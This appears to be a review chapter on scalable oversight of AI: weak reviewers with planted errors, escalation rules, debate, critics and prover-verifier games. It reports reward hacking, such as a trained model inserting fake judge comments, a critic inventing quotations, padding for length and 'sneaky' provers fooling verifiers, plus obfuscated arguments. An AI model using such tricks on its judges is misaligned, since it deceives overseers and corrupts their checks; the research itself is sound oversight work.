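Asking a reviewer to check the work is a cheaper way to help it find errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. One change turned "accuracy improves with depth" into "accuracy degrades with depth" while the tables still showed the improvement. Finding most of these errors depends more on carefully comparing parts of the paper than on specialist knowledge.

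Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. They detected 12.1% of the errors on average when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when prompted to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and the claims about figures against the figures.

The two models had different strengths. With the ordinary prompt and only the text, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%. Neither caught a reversed trend like the one about depth. When the figures were added, both models caught fewer errors overall and gave the papers higher scores. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

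Alharbi used the verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so we do not know how many false alarms it caused on sound ones. The stricter prompt for legal citations had mixed effects of this kind. Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and judged whether each review had found them, although a human check of 63 judgments matched its verdicts 92% of the time. Both models are much weaker than the current best models.

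With the verification prompt and only the paper's text, Qwen detected 22% of the errors and Pixtral 25%. The study did not report how many errors at least one of them caught. That share would be about 42% if their detections were independent, but only 25% if Pixtral found everything Qwen did. The study also had Qwen read both ordinary reviews and decide whether to accept the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as accepting every paper with an average score of at least 6.

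### Accept, reject or escalate

A developer can also save the strongest check for doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when a weaker reviewer should accept an answer, reject it or pass it to a stronger check. The weaker reviewer gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The basic rule assumes that these scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

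Let one strong check cost 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer cost a units and rejecting a correct one cost b units. The expected costs are then

- accept: a(1 − w)
- reject: bw
- escalate: 1

The proof is to choose the option with the lowest loss at each score w. As w rises, the loss from accepting falls, the loss from rejecting rises, and the loss from escalating stays the same. Rejecting is therefore best below w = 1/b, accepting above w = 1 − 1/a, and escalating in between.

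Suppose a wrong acceptance costs as much as a = 10 strong checks and a wrong rejection as much as b = 5. The reviewer should reject answers that score below 1/b = 0.2, accept those above 1 − 1/a = 0.9 and escalate the rest. At a score of 0.6, accepting would cost 4 strong checks on average and rejecting 3, so it is better to pay for one strong check. If mistakes cost so little that 1/b is larger than 1 − 1/a, a strong check is never worth its cost.

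Rejecting an answer is especially harmful when there is no alternative. In one of Iyengar's tests, a reviewer filtered a coding agent's only attempt at each problem. The share of problems solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the reviewer rejected correct solutions.

Calibration alone does not make a reviewer useful. If 70% of all answers are correct, a reviewer that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. With the costs above, it would escalate every answer. The rule saves money only if many scores are close to 0 or 1.

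Kiyani and colleagues tested an adaptive version of the rule on small Sudoku puzzles and mathematics problems, with DeepSeek-Chat as the weaker reviewer. Using a strong check on every Sudoku move solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.3 checks per puzzle. The adaptive rule solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks, and the weaker reviewer alone solved 33.6%. The rule reduced the number of strong checks less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weaker reviewer's scores separated right from wrong answers less clearly. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

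### When the cheap reviewer is confidently wrong

The basic rule fails when a wrong answer gets a high score, because the reviewer then accepts the answer and nobody checks it again. Suppose the reviewer gives a score of 0.95 to a group of answers of which only 70% are correct. The rule estimates the average cost of accepting one at 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units, but the real average is 10 × 0.3 = 3 units, three times the cost of a strong check.

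This could easily happen with a specialist generator. A reviewer calibrated on a weak model's answers may score a strong model's coherent mistakes as highly as its correct answers. A reviewer that lacks the relevant knowledge may not produce a doubtful score either. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the models never declined to judge a statement, however obscure.

The adaptive version therefore also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check. If the check finds that an answer above the acceptance threshold was wrong, the system raises the threshold. It gives these random checks extra weight, so one that had a 5% chance of happening counts 20 times as much as one that was certain to happen. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, this keeps the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections near limits the developer chooses, even if the weaker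 reviewer is badly calibrated.

Noticing a problem this way can take a long time when errors are rare. If 2% of 10,000 accepted answers are wrong and the system checks 5% of them at random, it makes 500 strong checks and finds about 10 of the 200 errors. The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers, so a reviewer could stay within the limit overall while accepting nearly every error in one narrow specialty. If wrong answers score as high as correct ones, no threshold can separate them, and staying within a strict limit requires sending almost everything to the strong check.

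The strong check must also be able to detect the error. For the Sudoku puzzles, it was a program that had the solution, and for the mathematics problems, it was GPT-4o with access to the correct answer. Without such help, a stronger reviewer model might make the same mistake as the weaker one. For a specialist model's work, it may be better to escalate to a different kind of check, such as a test run, a database search or a human expert's review.

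## Debate and solutions written to be checked

Sometimes the generator is the most capable model in its field, so no stronger model is available to review its work. The reviewer then has to use help from models as capable as the generator, even though their answers also need checking.

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question. In a common version, both write their arguments at the same time and can respond to each other in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and chooses an answer. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood when each side faces a capable opponent.

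Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge's position to that of a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. But a good model is usually right, so believing it works better in ordinary use than in these tests, where a judge that always believed the adviser would score 50%. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge that answers alone.

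### Debaters who can read what the judge cannot

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so they had information the judge lacked. They had three rounds of up to 150 words each and could quote from the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

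| Judge | Answering alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between that model and the model judge.

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This raised the judge's accuracy, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. More persuasive advisers, however, lowered the judge's accuracy.

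Much of the success may have come from the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges in one of Khan and colleagues' side tests did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

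### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues repeated the hidden-text test and added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. In these added tasks, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science questions, the judge lacked ability or knowledge rather than access to a document. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of each debate. The table compares how judges did on the text-only tasks with debate and when answering alone.

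| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did little or no better with debate than working alone. The results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges are the most informative here, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

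A debater can supply information the judge lacks by quoting it, and the judge needs little skill to use the quotation. If the judge lacks ability, the debater can only offer another argument, which takes ability to assess. The researchers read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case.

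Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup closer to ordinary use, in which the model chose which answer to defend. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges who heard only this model accepted its answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the model's wrong answers but also somewhat more of its correct ones. Because correct answers were far more common, debate did not raise overall accuracy on these tasks, and it lowered accuracy when the judges were weaker. A reviewer checking a specialist that is seldom wrong would face the same trade-off.

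### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement with newer models. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed, then argued its view. A weaker judge then accepted or rejected the answer. For comparison, the judge also reviewed answers that only the proposer had defended.

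The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one with correct answers as the positive class and one with wrong answers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (critic / judge) | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
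| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The range for Qwen3.5-122B comes from two versions of the judge's prompt. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones.

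The size of the ability gap does not explain these results. The critic helped in the two pairings with the widest gaps, but these were also the only two that used puzzles. Two programming pairings had almost the same gap (about 9 points) but different outcomes.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic had written. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

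One critique was enough. In the successful pairings, further rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and three colleagues, covers wider gaps in skill. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, the study compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the other system got stronger.

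### Non-experts judging science and medicine

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 questions on ten little-known topics in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Judges answered before and after reading a debate.

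| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who questioned a single adviser did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

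The result for human judges is encouraging but modest. Their accuracy started low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Most of the model judges answered most questions correctly from the start, so they had little room to improve. Gemma, which had the lowest starting accuracy of the models in the table, ended up no better than chance.

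In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and they were right 70.1% of the time. Model judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applied debate to clinical notes from MEDEC, the collection with planted errors. Two "expert" models analyzed each note, one with articles from the Mayo Clinic and the other with articles from WebMD. If they disagreed, each responded to the other's argument. A judge then read the exchange, but not the note, and checked the claims against both sources. The best version was 69.1% accurate, better than debate without sources or a single model with sources. Without sources, the debaters flagged too many correct notes.

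GPT-5 alone did better on the same kind of notes when it used the prompt that Myles and colleagues had improved. But the two studies used different models, so this does not show that debate made the results worse.

Judges can also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports a study in which 369 people judged debates between models about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used such tricks.

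No debate experiment appears to use legal work or pair a medically trained generator with a general-purpose judge.

### Training a model against a critic

All these experiments used models without further training, but Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method that rewards the winner. A model rewarded by a weak judge may learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problem, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

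In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the trained model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

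Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge became less reliable, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

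The researchers then widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning and limiting its reviews to 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. When the model could reply to the critique, accuracy recovered almost to the normal judge's level with a single critique. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing, perhaps because this judge was much weaker and the debaters were learning from its verdicts.

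The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### A flaw that no one can locate

Debate assumes that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can show where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) examines a case where this assumption fails, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, so that neither debater can feasibly find the false one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge the faulty step. A long proof by a specialist model could have the same structure by accident.

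The paper's solution is to let the honest debater give probabilities instead of naming a step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, but nobody can tell which. The honest debater can rate each step as 99% likely to be right. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The argument no longer looks convincing, even though no one has found the flaw. The other debater can win only by showing that some of these ratings are wrong, which is impossible if it can't tell the steps apart either. The paper proves that a protocol built on this idea favors the honest debater under certain conditions. One is that small errors in the ratings must not change the conclusion. A chain in which every step is essential may not meet this condition.

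Experiments have not yet settled whether this works in practice. Kenton and colleagues limited their critics to short critiques, and Elasky and colleagues note that the theory behind the objection does not directly apply to their format. Reviewers that search a proof piece by piece, such as OSVerify, face the same difficulty because they also have to find a specific error.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

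Another approach is to train the generator to write solutions that a weaker reviewer can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a GPT-4-family model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

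The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions higher than wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. As a "sneaky" prover, it tried to write wrong solutions that the verifier would also accept.

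In the second stage, a solution that scored above average earned a reward if it suited the prover's role and a penalty if it did not. A solution that scored below average always earned a penalty, so the prover had to be convincing in either role. The next verifier then trained on the new sneaky solutions, which taught it to resist them.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got faster and better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's simpler ones. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

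The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

The method also seemed to need the right gap in computing power between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training used between about one thousandth and one sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two were equal, the verifier did not become more robust, and the solutions were hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

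*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses two models to try to make solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. One model solves the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution. The solver never changes, so it loses no accuracy. The rewritten solutions appeared clearer, but the study did not test them on people.

Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on school mathematics problems with known answers. Such answers are scarce in much specialist work, and school mathematics requires few specialist facts. Clear writing can help a reviewer find a faulty step, but not determine whether an unfamiliar fact is true.
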